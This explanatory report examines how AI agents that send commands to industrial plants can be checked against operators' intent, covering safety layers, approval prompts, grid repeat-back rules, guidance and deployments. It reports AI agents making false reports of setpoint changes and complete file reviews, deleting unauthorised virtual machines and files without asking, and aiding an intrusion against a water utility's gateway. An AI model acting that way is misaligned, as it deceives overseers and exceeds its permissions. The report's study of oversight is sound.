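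In each run, Joo and Kim gave the agent one of two goals. In eight runs, it had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber from below −24°C to between −24 and −21°C. (The dew point is the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, so a higher one means damper air.) In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6°C, and any rise from 0.3 to 0.9°C counted as success.

GLM-5.2 ran both tasks. It is a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran only the dew-point task. A supervising program set the task, prompted the agent every ten minutes to continue, and restored the original setpoint at the end. It also ended a run after five refusals in a row or if one of the plant's safety rules required it. The design had no step for a person to approve commands.

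### How the safety layer decides

Every command passes through the same software, which makes four checks in order.

1. The setpoint is on the list for this run.
2. The new value is within the permitted range.
3. No person has written to the plant recently.
4. The change respects the limits on a single step, on change within an hour and on cumulative change, and enough time has passed since the last one.

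If a command passes, the layer writes the value, reads it back and logs it. It logs refusals too.

Each run's list contained one setpoint. For the dew point, it was the air handler's humidity setpoint, between 3% and 7%. For the chamber temperature, it was the supply air temperature, between 15 and 21°C, with a cumulative change of at most 3°C.

Only the third check responds to what an operator is doing. Someone who has just changed a setpoint by hand probably has a reason that the agent wasn't given. Nobody wrote values to the plant by hand during the runs, so this check never refused a command.

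Joo and Kim told the agent its goal but not which setpoint it could change or by how much, so it had to learn both from the refused commands.

### Which refusals stopped a sensible command

The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it in 14 runs. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that was not on the list, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step.

| Refused command | Number | Would it have served the goal? |
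|---|---|---|
| Change the chilled-water setpoint | 11 | Probably, when warming the chamber |
| Change the desiccant-rotor setpoint | 3 | Perhaps slightly |
| Change the fan setpoint | 1 | Unclear, and too little airflow has stopped this plant before |
| Go beyond the cumulative limit | 9 | Often, though waiting may have been better |
| Take too large a step | 1 | Unclear, but smaller steps might have reached the same value |

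The chilled-water commands followed advice in the plant's own engineering knowledge to adjust that setpoint together with the supply-air temperature. The air passes both a chilled coil and electric heaters, so raising the supply-air temperature alone presumably makes the heaters work against the coil. An engineer who wanted a warmer chamber might well have changed both. The same command would have had little effect on the dew point, which stayed within its usual fluctuations when Joo and colleagues raised the chilled water from 5 to 7°C. Joo and Kim give only one total for both tasks, so the eleven commands could include some from each.

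In one dew-point run, the agent first tried to adjust the rotor, was refused, and raised the humidity setpoint ten seconds later. The refusal probably did no harm, because in the earlier study slowing the rotor from 60 to 50 Hz had moved the chamber's dew point by no more than 0.1°C.

The cumulative limit is harder to judge. The chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2°C for each degree the supply air warms, so a rise of 0.6°C needs a supply air change of 3 to 4°C, and the limit was 3°C. An agent that asked for more was pursuing the goal it had been given. But the chamber also has a time constant of about three hours, so it completes only about 63% of its response in that time. One run ended after 41 minutes because the agent kept asking for further changes. That was far too early to tell whether the first ones had been enough, and an operator would probably have waited.

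None of the refusals clearly stopped the agent from acting against its stated goal. Fifteen of them enforced the researchers' wish that only one setpoint should move, which they had kept from the agent. The 41% refusal rate therefore doesn't measure how often the agent disobeyed. The agent tried forbidden setpoints 15 times in 14 runs, or about once per run, which is roughly what one would expect if it had to learn which setpoints were allowed afresh each time.

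### A permission list in place of a request

A list like this can stand in for intent because someone who knows the run's purpose has decided which setpoint it needs. The list is therefore much narrower than an operator account's standing permissions. It can catch a command with the wrong target, as can a Modbus adapter restricted to tank 1's address.

The list does not restrict the direction of a change, though. The layer let the agent raise the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%. It would presumably also have accepted a change from 5% to 4%, which would have dried the air when the request was to make it more humid. It also would not detect that somebody had cancelled the request.

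Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that systems should assess separately whether an action follows the rules and whether it does what the user wanted. The first question has a yes-or-no answer that a log can later confirm, but the second can only be estimated, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind, even afterwards. They propose that the system report both answers and require more confidence for actions that are harder to undo. This is a position paper without experiments, and even if nobody can observe intent, an operator can at least say whether the wrong tank went down.

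Bhatia and Neuman also object to counting every correct refusal as a success. In their example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands biometric identification and a full bank history. A security monitor rightly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated. They propose attaching a cleanup action to each permission, to be run if the task stops halfway. In the Korean runs, the program similarly restored the old setpoint even after it stopped a run. That works for a chamber temperature, but refilling a half-drained tank is less clearly right if the maintenance crew has already opened it.

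*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging narrow permissions by false denials and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop. Joo and Kim count refusals but not false denials. To count those, they would have to estimate what each refused command would have done. Joo and colleagues' digital twin of this plant could perhaps provide such estimates, at least for the setpoints it models.

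An engineer can't write a separate list for each request at a plant that takes many different ones. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes deriving the permission from the user's trusted request, in a form that can narrow the agent's existing authority but never widen it. For a request like "make the air less dry", this requires a step that identifies the humidity setpoint as the right one to allow. If that step allows every setpoint connected to the goal, the permission will again include the chilled water and the rotor.

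### Setpoint changes that never happened

The agents brought the dew point or temperature into its band in 12 of the 14 runs, but in at least four runs the agent reported setpoint changes it had not made.

In the worst case, GLM-5.2 sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes during a temperature run. In that time it reported five setpoint changes, four of them with supposed readback values. Twice it detected that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant. An operator who believed these reports would have looked for a fault in a controller that was working properly.

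Joo and Kim also had two language models compare each factual claim the agent made with the readings and tool results available in that turn. Depending on the run, 24% to 68% of GLM-5.2's claims were unsupported, many of them in turns where it had called no tool. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the plant's readings each turn, and 4% to 19% of its claims were unsupported. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two judges, but the other judge, Claude Opus 5.5, gave very similar shares across the runs. In two GLM-5.2 runs, the program put current readings in every prompt and asked again when the agent answered without calling a tool. The unsupported share was 31% to 38% in these runs and 47% to 59% in similar runs without this help, but the runs with help were also shorter.

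These false reports differ from the ones that follow a broken tool. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made tools return unusable data to an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under their standard prompt, the model misrepresented the result 45% of the time when the tool reported success but the value was redacted, and never when the tool reported an error. Clear error messages therefore help, and the safety layer's refusals were presumably clear enough. But an agent that never sends the command gets no error message, and the study didn't cover that case because it forced a tool call in every test.

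GPT-5.6 Sol's better record on the plant also does not guarantee that it will report its work accurately or stay within its instructions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files they had opened. GPT-5.6 Sol left at least one file unopened in 59 of 100 runs, and in 34 of those it claimed a complete review. OpenAI's own safety report on the model describes a user who authorised it to delete three named virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it deleted files and stopped work on three others without asking. This is the same kind of mistake as the wrong-tank error, and restricting the model to a list of permitted machines would have prevented it.

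### What an operator can learn without asking the agent

Suppose the operator asks for a warmer chamber and the agent replies that it has raised the supply-air setpoint to 18°C and read back 18°C. The agent could give this reply whether its command was accepted, refused, or never sent.

The chamber temperature doesn't prove whether the agent acted. In the four successful temperature runs, the 30-minute average had risen by at least 0.3°C within 57 to 65 minutes of the first command. By Joo and Kim's figures, and assuming a simple exponential response, the permitted 3°C change would have added less than 0.2°C by then. Some of the warming therefore probably had another cause, or the chamber responds faster than those figures suggest. In the two unsuccessful runs, the chamber had started out warmer than its equilibrium after other people's experiments, so it could have ended outside the band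 even if the agent had acted.

Three other records do separate the cases, provided the operator reads them directly.

| What happened | Safety layer's log | Setpoint in the PLC | Supply-air temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent no command | No entry | Old value | No response |
| The layer refused the command | Refusal | Old value | No response |
| The layer accepted it, but the equipment failed to respond | Accepted | New value | No response |
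| The layer accepted it and the equipment responded | Accepted | New value | Moves towards the new value |

The last column is useful because supply air temperature follows its setpoint closely. In the earlier study, a setpoint step from 20 to 22°C raised the temperature by 2.0°C. None of these records contains the operator's request, so the operator still has to compare 18°C with what they asked for.

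Joo and Kim conclude that the record of what was done should be the layer's log rather than the agent's account. Having a second language model check the account would be a poor substitute for the log. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that models asked to spot false claims of success did little better than chance because confident wording misled them. In Advani's customer-service tests, agents falsely claimed success in 45% to 47% of failed airline and retail tasks, but in 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This difference is consistent with the case for independent read-back, though the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

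*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude models writing recipes for a physical machine that coats glass with layers a few nanometres thick. The control software reported success as soon as it accepted a command, before the machine had acted on it. It accepted one wrongly formatted command and discarded it without logging anything, so a power supply that was off appeared to the caller to be on. In the first run, no plasma formed, but the agent missed this because a reading was outdated. A person saw the problem and ordered the abort. The agent still reported that the machine had deposited part of a layer.

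Even an accurate log would not have shown the largest error. A recipe that passed every software check produced mirrors whose layers repeated at intervals 20% too long, which X-ray measurements revealed. Another run completed all its steps on an empty holder, which a same-day thickness check revealed. People recorded both measurements, so the results did not depend on the agent's account. Once the agent received the X-ray results, its next two mirrors were within 2.3% and 0.8% of the target.

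## Human approval: what official guidance asks for and what a confirmation can catch

Most of the gates described so far pass a doubtful command to a person, and several researchers recommend that a person approve every risky one. Whether human approval checks intent depends on who approves, what they see and how long they have to decide. Grid operators' well-developed way of checking each other's instructions is a useful comparison.

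### How grid operators repeat an order back

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and enforces reliability standards for high-voltage grids. Its standard COM-002-4, *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, covers instructions such as "open line 9–14". The US regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, approved it in April 2015 in *Communications Reliability Standards*, which lists three-part communication among the requirements. The three parts are as follows.

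1. The issuer gives the instruction.
2. The receiver repeats it, not necessarily word for word, or asks to hear it again.
3. The issuer confirms a correct repetition or reissues the instruction after a wrong one. If the receiver doesn't answer or doesn't understand, the issuer takes some other action.

Each rule in the standard catches a different error.

| Rule | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| The receiver repeats the instruction | The receiver misheard the equipment, the value or the action |
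| The issuer confirms the repetition | The issuer misspoke, and notices on hearing it back |
| The issuer acts if there is no answer | The instruction never arrived |
| Companies agree on a format for times | Two control rooms in different time zones read "two o'clock" differently |
| Companies agree on names for shared equipment | Two companies use different names for the same line |

Repeat-back checks intent because the issuer, who knows what they meant, hears what the receiver understood before the receiver acts. It does not catch an order the issuer meant but shouldn't have given. Opening a line led to the Wyoming blackout, but PacifiCorp's operators intended to open it, so they would have confirmed a correct repetition of the order.

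SnoPUD's *Communications*, the switching rules of one utility in Washington State, also requires the system operator to speak directly to the employee in charge of the switch. If an agent took the operator's request and passed on its own version, the two would no longer be speaking directly.

COM-002-4 requires repeat-back only for spoken instructions from one person to another, so it does not require an agent to repeat a typed request. A utility could add such a rule, but it would have to choose carefully what gets repeated. A technician's rephrasing of an order is some evidence that they understood it, but a language model can rephrase "lower tank 1 to 60%" perfectly and still write to tank 2. A useful repetition would have to come from separate software that translates the actual write back into the plant's own terms.

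Repeating an order takes time, and one industry commenter on a draft of the standard objected that it could make an already strained situation worse (comments collected in NERC, 2013). The final standard is nevertheless strictest in emergencies, when a single missed repetition is a violation. In normal operation, a missed repetition isn't in itself a violation, but grid companies must have a protocol, train their operators in it and assess every year whether they follow it.

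### What security agencies advise

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Operational technology includes industrial control systems. If the AI only makes recommendations, a plant can put them through its existing process for approving changes. The agencies warn that if the AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. They suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to determine when a person steps in.

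The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They prefer designs that push data out of the plant network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. An agent that writes setpoints needs to send commands into the network, so it would not fit that preference.

For logging, they recommend giving an AI an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. This would help in substations, where an agent working through an operator's screen would presumably appear in the logs as the operator. A plant should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. Staff should keep practising manual operation and learn to check the AI's output by other means, including their own senses.

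A second document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), deals specifically with agents built on language models. Six agencies from five countries wrote it, mainly for office and business IT. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of plant control. They also recommend that a human approve any high-impact action before it is taken, and that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

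This document comes closer to addressing intent, since it lists agents misinterpreting human intent as a common risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the warning in August in response to an incident. The table separates the recommendations that concern intent from those that concern only access or safety.

| Recommendation | Document | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Safety thresholds and a return to non-AI control | CISA | Safety |
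| A distinct AI identity in the logs | CISA | Accountability |
| Minimum privileges, and fresh credentials for high-impact actions | Australian Signals Directorate | Access |
| A human in the loop for active control | CISA | Safety, and intent if the person knows the request |
| Human approval before high-impact actions | Australian Signals Directorate | Safety, and intent if the person knows the request |
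| Validation that the system has interpreted intent correctly before it acts | Australian Signals Directorate | Intent |
| Comparison of the agent's current objectives with an approved baseline | Australian Signals Directorate | Intent, as far as the baseline records it |

The last two recommendations are what an operator would want, but the agencies give each a single line and don't explain how to carry it out. They don't specify what a record of intent should contain or how accurate the interpretation has to be.

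One of their scenarios also shows that an agent needs to know whose intent counts. A malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Comparing the action with the request would not catch the problem, because the insider did ask for the deletion.

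Neither document is binding. The CISA document states that all actions taken under it are voluntary, and the Australian document makes recommendations. COM-002-4 is binding, but its repeat-back rule applies to people talking to each other.

### What European law will require

The European Union's binding AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Organisations that use such systems must ensure that the overseers are competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

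These duties are not yet in force. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July moved the start date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into machinery and other regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that if a high-risk system is already in service by the relevant date, the duties will apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private plant that installs an assistant in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities come under a separate rule.

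The Act's oversight duties concern a person's ability to understand and stop the system. They don't require anyone to approve each command beforehand or to compare it with a request. An agent that only adjusts setpoints to save energy may also fall outside the category if it doesn't count as a safety component.

### An approval step that the model cannot skip

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for a transmission control room that cannot carry out certain actions without approval. This rule comes partly from the AI Act and partly from control-room practice, where certified operators make switching decisions.

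The assistant works with a model of the Greek transmission network with 35 buses and 46 lines. It can use nine tools, which retrieve data, run simulations and start forecasts. None of them switches real grid equipment. Three of the tools need human approval. One simulates the loss of a line, and the other two start forecasts.

1. The language model proposes a tool and its arguments, such as the lines to take out in the simulation.
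2. Software outside the model checks that the tool is on the list and that the arguments are valid.
3. If the tool needs approval, the software holds the call, and the dashboard shows the operator an explanation and an approval prompt.
4. The operator approves with a separate action in the dashboard. Typing "yes" into the chat doesn't count.
5. The software runs exactly the call that the operator approved. The approval works once and by default expires after five minutes.

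The operator can also open a panel that lists the tool calls and whether each passed validation. When the assistant answers a question, the software fills in each number from the underlying results, with its unit and time, and names the source. The model writes the surrounding commentary.

Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks five times with one fairly small language model, and then three times with each of four models. The tasks included false claims of authority and attempts to reuse an old approval. No model got an action that required approval to run without it. With the software layer removed, nothing else blocked the action, and the same small model carried it out in all 45 runs that should have needed approval.

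The tests are good evidence that the model could not get around the approval step. They do not measure how well approval works as a check, because a test script approved the proposals in place of an operator.

In three runs, the task asked for two lines but the model proposed only one. The rule that every gated action needs approval held in these runs, as it did in all the others. The three proposals failed a separate check that compared each proposal with the arguments the task had asked for, and the other 57 of 60 passed. That 95% pass rate is a rough figure because the 60 runs were 12 tasks repeated five times. This comparison was possible because Mylonas and colleagues had written down the right arguments in advance. In a control room, the operator would have to notice that a line was missing.

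The model also chose the wrong data or settings in 11 of 310 other runs, such as the hour next to the one requested or a forecast of generation instead of load. Every number it returned was genuine and correctly labelled, so an attentive operator could spot the mistake, but anyone who missed it might base a decision on the answer to a different question.

The ordinary dashboard takes five to eight interactions to produce the same results as one request to the assistant. The drawback is that the single request skips the steps in which the operator selects the source and the hour. Mylonas and colleagues plan to add a list of easily confused sources so that the software prompts the operator to specify which one they meant. This is closer to repeat-back than an approval button is, because it raises the ambiguity before the assistant retrieves anything.

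### What the prompt has to show

An operator can reject a wrong command only if the prompt makes the mistake visible. The table applies three kinds of prompt to the tank example, in which the operator asked the agent to bring tank 1 down to 60% before maintenance. The verdicts assume that the operator reads every prompt carefully. They are inferred from the example and have not been tested.

| Outcome | The agent's own summary | The exact command in plant terms | The exact command, the original request and the job's status |
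|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tank | No; the summary would name tank 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong unit | No; the summary would give 60% | Yes; the prompt would give 6% | Yes |
| Cancelled maintenance | No | Only if the operator has heard about it | Yes, if someone has updated the job |
| Text in a work order | Probably; the operator had asked for no change | Probably | Yes; there is no request to display |
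| Harmful side effect | No | Only if the operator remembers the district | Only if the operator remembers the district |

The agent's own summary is a poor basis for approval because it contains the same mistake as the command. An agent that confuses the two registers will describe the write as a change to tank 1. A summary can also be false, as when the agents at the Korean plant reported setpoint changes they had never made. The exact command is much more informative, but the software has to translate register addresses into equipment names using the plant's list. An error in that list would mislead the operator too.

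Displaying the original request matters most when the approver is not the person who made it. A supervisor who sees only "tank 1: 80% to 60%" can judge whether the change is safe, but not whether a colleague wanted it. In repeat-back, by contrast, the person who gave the instruction always confirms it.

None of the three prompts reliably catches the side effect on the hilltop district. To catch it, a prompt would also need to include a prediction from a plant model, which, like the grid gates, depends on correct data.

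### Two thousand prompts in a shift

In the earlier illustration, an agent sends 2,000 commands per shift, two of them unintended. If the operator spends 20 seconds on each confirmation prompt, reading all 2,000 takes just over 11 hours.

Suppose the operator does manage it, and rejects 90% of the wrong commands and 2% of the right ones. The operator would then reject about 42 commands in a shift, 40 of them needlessly, and would soon learn that rejecting a command is nearly always a mistake, while approving everything is right 99.9% of the time. The engineer in veganmosfet's story reached the same conclusion and set the prompt to "always accept".

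The agencies recognise parts of this problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators, and that people who rely too heavily on an AI can miss safety information that the AI also missed.

Time pressure makes careful reading even harder. In the simulated chemical plant, a failed reflux pump left about five minutes to act after detection. Mylonas and colleagues allow five minutes for an approval, so an operator who used all of that time would have approved the remedy just as the plant stopped. Waiting for approval also widens the execution gap that D'Agati and colleagues describe, because the plant can change in the meantime.

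These arguments rest on arithmetic and plausible psychology, and the agent tests described so far add few measurements. Booz Allen used human approvers, but they were overseeing attacks they had agreed to, so their decisions do not show how well people catch mistakes. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that hostile messages could lead simulated operator teams made up of language models into unsafe states, but a rule-based program gave the approvals. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room simulation that would measure whether operators notice when the assistant has used the wrong source. That would be a good start, though noticing a wrong source is a different task from rejecting a command.

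### Keeping approval for rare, serious actions

People shouldn't approve every command. The Australian guidance recommends classifying actions by their potential impact, their likelihood and whether they can be undone, and requiring approval where an error would have serious consequences. If 20 of the 2,000 commands need approval, the operator could spend two minutes on each, enough to look at the tank's trend or phone the maintenance crew, and use only 40 minutes of the shift. Needless rejections would also become rare enough for the operator to take each one seriously.

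This is a convincing answer to the problem of volume, but no human checks the other 1,980 commands. An unintended command, such as one that drains the wrong tank, might well fall below the impact threshold. For these commands, a plant would need software that compares each one with a record of the request, as the execution grant does for payments. The Australian guidance suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. That is probably weaker than it sounds, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

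Small commands can also add up to a large change. An agent that lowers a tank's level by one per cent twenty times makes a total change that would have needed approval as a single command. The approval threshold therefore has to cover cumulative changes, as the safety layer at the Korean plant did.

A fixed list of serious actions will also miss actions that are serious only in certain circumstances. Opening line 13–14 is usually routine, but it is dangerous when a crew is about to start work on line 9–14 and expects that line to be dead. A rule based on the type of command would treat both cases alike. A better rule would require approval for any switching near equipment with an open work permit and send the prompt to the operator in contact with the crew. That operator could repeat the order back to the crew before anyone touches the line.

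## Working plants: deployed controllers and incident records

Nearly all the measurements so far come from simulators, test rigs and one research plant. Commercial sites have let machine-learning software operate valves and cooling equipment since at least 2018, and the companies involved report good results. But this software optimizes a fixed objective and takes no instructions in ordinary language. Language-model assistants are also in use, but the ones with published details advise people and do not send commands to equipment.

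### Two valves on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at its Yokkaichi plant in Japan. At one distillation column, conventional control could not hold the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The company gave this job to a reinforcement-learning controller, software that learns by trial and error to maximise a score called a reward. The control-system maker Yokogawa developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

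The controller learned by trial and error on a simulator built from plant data. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of Control Global's conference coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that engineers then reviewed the controller's behaviour and sent it back for more training if they found the behaviour hard to explain or the energy benefit unclear. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the valve settings they accepted into the control system themselves. The controller operated the valves directly only after that, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators can stop the AI and return to ordinary control.

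In January and February 2022, the controller ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted it after almost a year of testing, in which it used 40% less steam than manual control. An ENEOS manager now says it has been in routine production for more than four years. All these figures come from the vendor and its customer, which both have an interest in the project looking good. Still, a controller that kept upsetting the column would probably not have stayed in use this long.

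The plant probably hasn't used the same version of the controller throughout. Yokogawa said in its 2023 announcement that the same model still worked after the plant made modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, which includes interviews with plant staff, a new version started in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown.

During the first 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant judged the AI by its results, and the model in use keeps the level within 5% of its target. Scoring each move against what an operator would have done, as the Stuttgart experiment did, would presumably have counted some good moves as errors.

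Yokogawa has since commissioned several controllers of the same type at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, in a unit that removes acid gases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* gives preliminary results of 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less power. This plant also kept its existing interlocks.

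### Cooling data centres and other buildings

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's system for cooling its data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence actions and picks those that use the least energy within safety constraints.

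The chosen actions are first checked against a list of constraints that the data centre's operators wrote. The local control system then checks them against its own constraints, so it can catch a bad instruction from the cloud. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, which returns the cooling to its ordinary rules. Google's engineers deliberately kept the permitted operating range narrow, giving up some savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. This account is from 2018, so the system may work differently today.

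Google's system may not use reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it for lack of a public primary source ruling out predictive control, a method that forecasts the effect of each option and picks the best. The survey instead includes a later project by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports that project's live experiments at two sites, which were not a long-term deployment. Compared with Trane's usual controller, energy savings were about 9% on a university campus and 13% in a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

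The fixed objective matters more for checking intent than the type of algorithm does. Google's operators want the same thing every five minutes, to use less energy within the limits, so a check against those limits covers most of what they want.

### Why these successes say little about misread requests

At Yokkaichi, engineers wrote the plant's purpose into the reward before the controller started work, then had months to compare its behaviour with what they wanted. An assistant that takes requests gets a new goal with each one, such as "lower tank 1 to 60% before maintenance", and nobody can spend six months reviewing how it interprets each request.

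A controller of this kind can't make most of the mistakes in the tank example. It operates only two valves, so it can't choose the wrong tank. Engineers set its units of measurement once, during installation. It doesn't read work orders, so nobody can hide an instruction in one.

If a crew needs the column level lower for a day, the controller will still keep pushing it back to the usual target until somebody changes the target or switches the AI off. Four years of steady operation are good evidence that learned software can control a difficult column, but almost no evidence about software that has to work out what a person meant.

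The way the controller was introduced would carry over better than the results. A plant could run a language-model assistant for six months, have operators enter its proposed commands by hand, and record which ones they corrected and why. This would provide figures on the translation of operator intent into commands, which the studies of intent records lack.

### Language models that advise but do not write

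GE Vernova has deployed a language-model assistant with read-only access at two gas power plants. Fu and Gabriel (2026) explain in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* that it helps engineers trace which conditions in the control logic could have caused an emergency shutdown. At one plant, this logic forms a network of about 221,000 items across seven controllers.

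The language model has a small role even in answering questions. If simple rules cannot classify a question, the model assigns it to one of eight types or declines it. Fixed software then searches the control logic, and the model explains the results. In a test with 40 questions, the fixed search used a twentieth as much text and took a third as long as an earlier version in which the model planned the search itself.

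The software's handling of ambiguous names would be useful for commands too. In one of the controllers, the block name `RUNG_1` occurs in more than 150 places. When an engineer gives an ambiguous name like this, the software lists the possible matches and has the engineer choose. An agent that did the same when an operator said "the tank" would catch some wrong-tank errors before writing anything. It would not catch errors where the name is clear but the model picks the wrong register.

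Other products in refineries and chemical plants also leave the action to people.

- Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant uses language models to analyse plant data and advise operators, according to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant*. In a pilot at a Texas refinery, it forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm (BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*).
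- Honeywell also plans a platform for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria that will help engineers evaluate adjustments, as Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* reports.
- The chemical company Evonik uses models at plants in Germany and Belgium that recommend operating conditions. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes them as a mix of AI and process equations. Operators review the recommendations, but Evonik is developing a way to send results to the control system automatically.

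TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* likewise finds that agents in industry mostly coordinate work and recommend actions, and that few are in production use.

A brief search (one query of research preprints and one of news reports) found no language-model agent that sends commands to equipment in ordinary commercial service. The search did not cover Chinese deployments, and a company might well choose not to publicise such an agent. The nearest published case is the Korean research plant where Joo and Kim let agents change setpoints for a few hours at a time.

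| System | Language model? | Writes to equipment? | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS distillation column | No | Yes, two valves | ENEOS and Yokogawa |
| Fadhili gas treatment | No | Yes | Aramco and Yokogawa, through Engineer Live |
| Google data-centre cooling | No | Yes | Gamble and Gao, for Google |
| GE Vernova control-logic assistant | Yes | No | Fu and Gabriel, for GE Vernova |
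| Honeywell operations assistant | Yes | No | The companies, through BIC Magazine |
| Evonik process models | No | Not yet | Evonik, through Chemical Processing |
| Korean research plant | Yes | Yes, one setpoint per run | Joo and Kim |

This division may not last. Google's cooling system also began by making recommendations, in 2016. Its operators found that carrying them out took too much effort and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. Operators who copy an assistant's advice into a control system by hand will probably ask the same question.

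### An AI that found the gateway in Monterrey

The best-documented case of someone using a language model against a working utility's control system dates from January 2026, when an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The security company Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the intrusion, mostly AI-written scripts. Its *AI in the Breach* describes how the intruder used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

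While exploring the network, Claude found a server with an industrial gateway, which links office computers to the equipment that runs the water system. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in control systems. Claude identified the gateway as important, found that its login page asked for only a password, and read the vendor's documentation. It compiled a list of default and utility-specific passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control network.

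Accounts differ on how much of this the intruder ordered. Dragos emphasises that Claude picked out the gateway independently. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a summary from the water sector's security body, reports that the model recommended the password attack as well as running it. But Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that the model attacked the gateway on instruction. If the attack was the model's idea, the model was extending its user's goal to equipment the user had not mentioned, which would also be worrying in an operator's assistant.

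A password check kept Claude out in this case. The check tests whether a sender is accepted, and Claude would have passed it with the right password. No command reached a controller, so the case provides no evidence about how the utility's equipment would have handled one.

More recent warnings about AI-driven attacks also do not report commands sent to industrial equipment. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) summarises a November FBI alert about ARTEX, an agent-based hacking tool that attackers have used against energy and manufacturing companies, among others. The tool automates stages from reconnaissance to data theft. On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) also describes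 break-ins and stolen data rather than commands to pumps or breakers.

### Water controllers that accepted a new password

In the summer of 2026, attackers reached controllers at US water utilities over the internet. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, covers reports from utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. The attackers connected to two models of small Rockwell PLC, changed the controllers' network addresses, and enabled and set passwords, so staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding.

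CISA (2026) adds that the attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that in August, CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July. Not all of the targeted systems were disrupted.

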